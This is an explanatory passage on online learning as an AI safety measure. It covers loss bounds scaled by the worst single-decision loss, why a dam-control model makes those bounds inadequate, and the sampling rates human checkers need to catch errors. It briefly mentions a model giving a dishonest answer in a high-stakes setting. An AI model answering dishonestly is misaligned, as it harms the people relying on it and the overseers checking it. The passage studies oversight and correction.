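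In many applications, a low average loss is enough. If the model sets the pumps for a garden pond, a bad decision does little harm and the owner notices it the next day. The total loss over many decisions is then what matters, and the model can keep learning from the cases that arise, so a change in their distribution does only temporary harm. Let ρ be the largest possible loss from one decision, and k the number of decisions before the model has learned from the latest data. For convex losses, standard results on online learning limit the total excess loss over T decisions to order ρk√T, so the average excess loss per decision is at most of order ρk/√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, ρk/√T is 0.1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.01 after a million.

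Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them this result is expected but not proved. The bound is also useful only if ρ is small. If the model controls a dam and a single decision can incur a loss of 10,000 units, the bound on the average loss after 10,000 decisions is 1,000 units per decision, and the first failure could be the disaster. UK AISI therefore regards continued training as an incomplete solution where a single dishonest answer could be dangerous. One simple approach it mentions is to average over many outputs so that no single answer decides the outcome, but this doesn't help when the outputs share the same mistake.

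Someone also has to find the errors. Christiano notes that a limit on the number of mistakes holds only while the model keeps learning, because a model that has stopped can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. If people check a random 1% of decisions, the model makes on average 100 bad decisions for each one they catch, so ten corrections would correspond to about 1,000 bad decisions.

The corrections must also come from an accurate source. Retraining every night on the gauge readings from case B would never remove the 2 cm offset.
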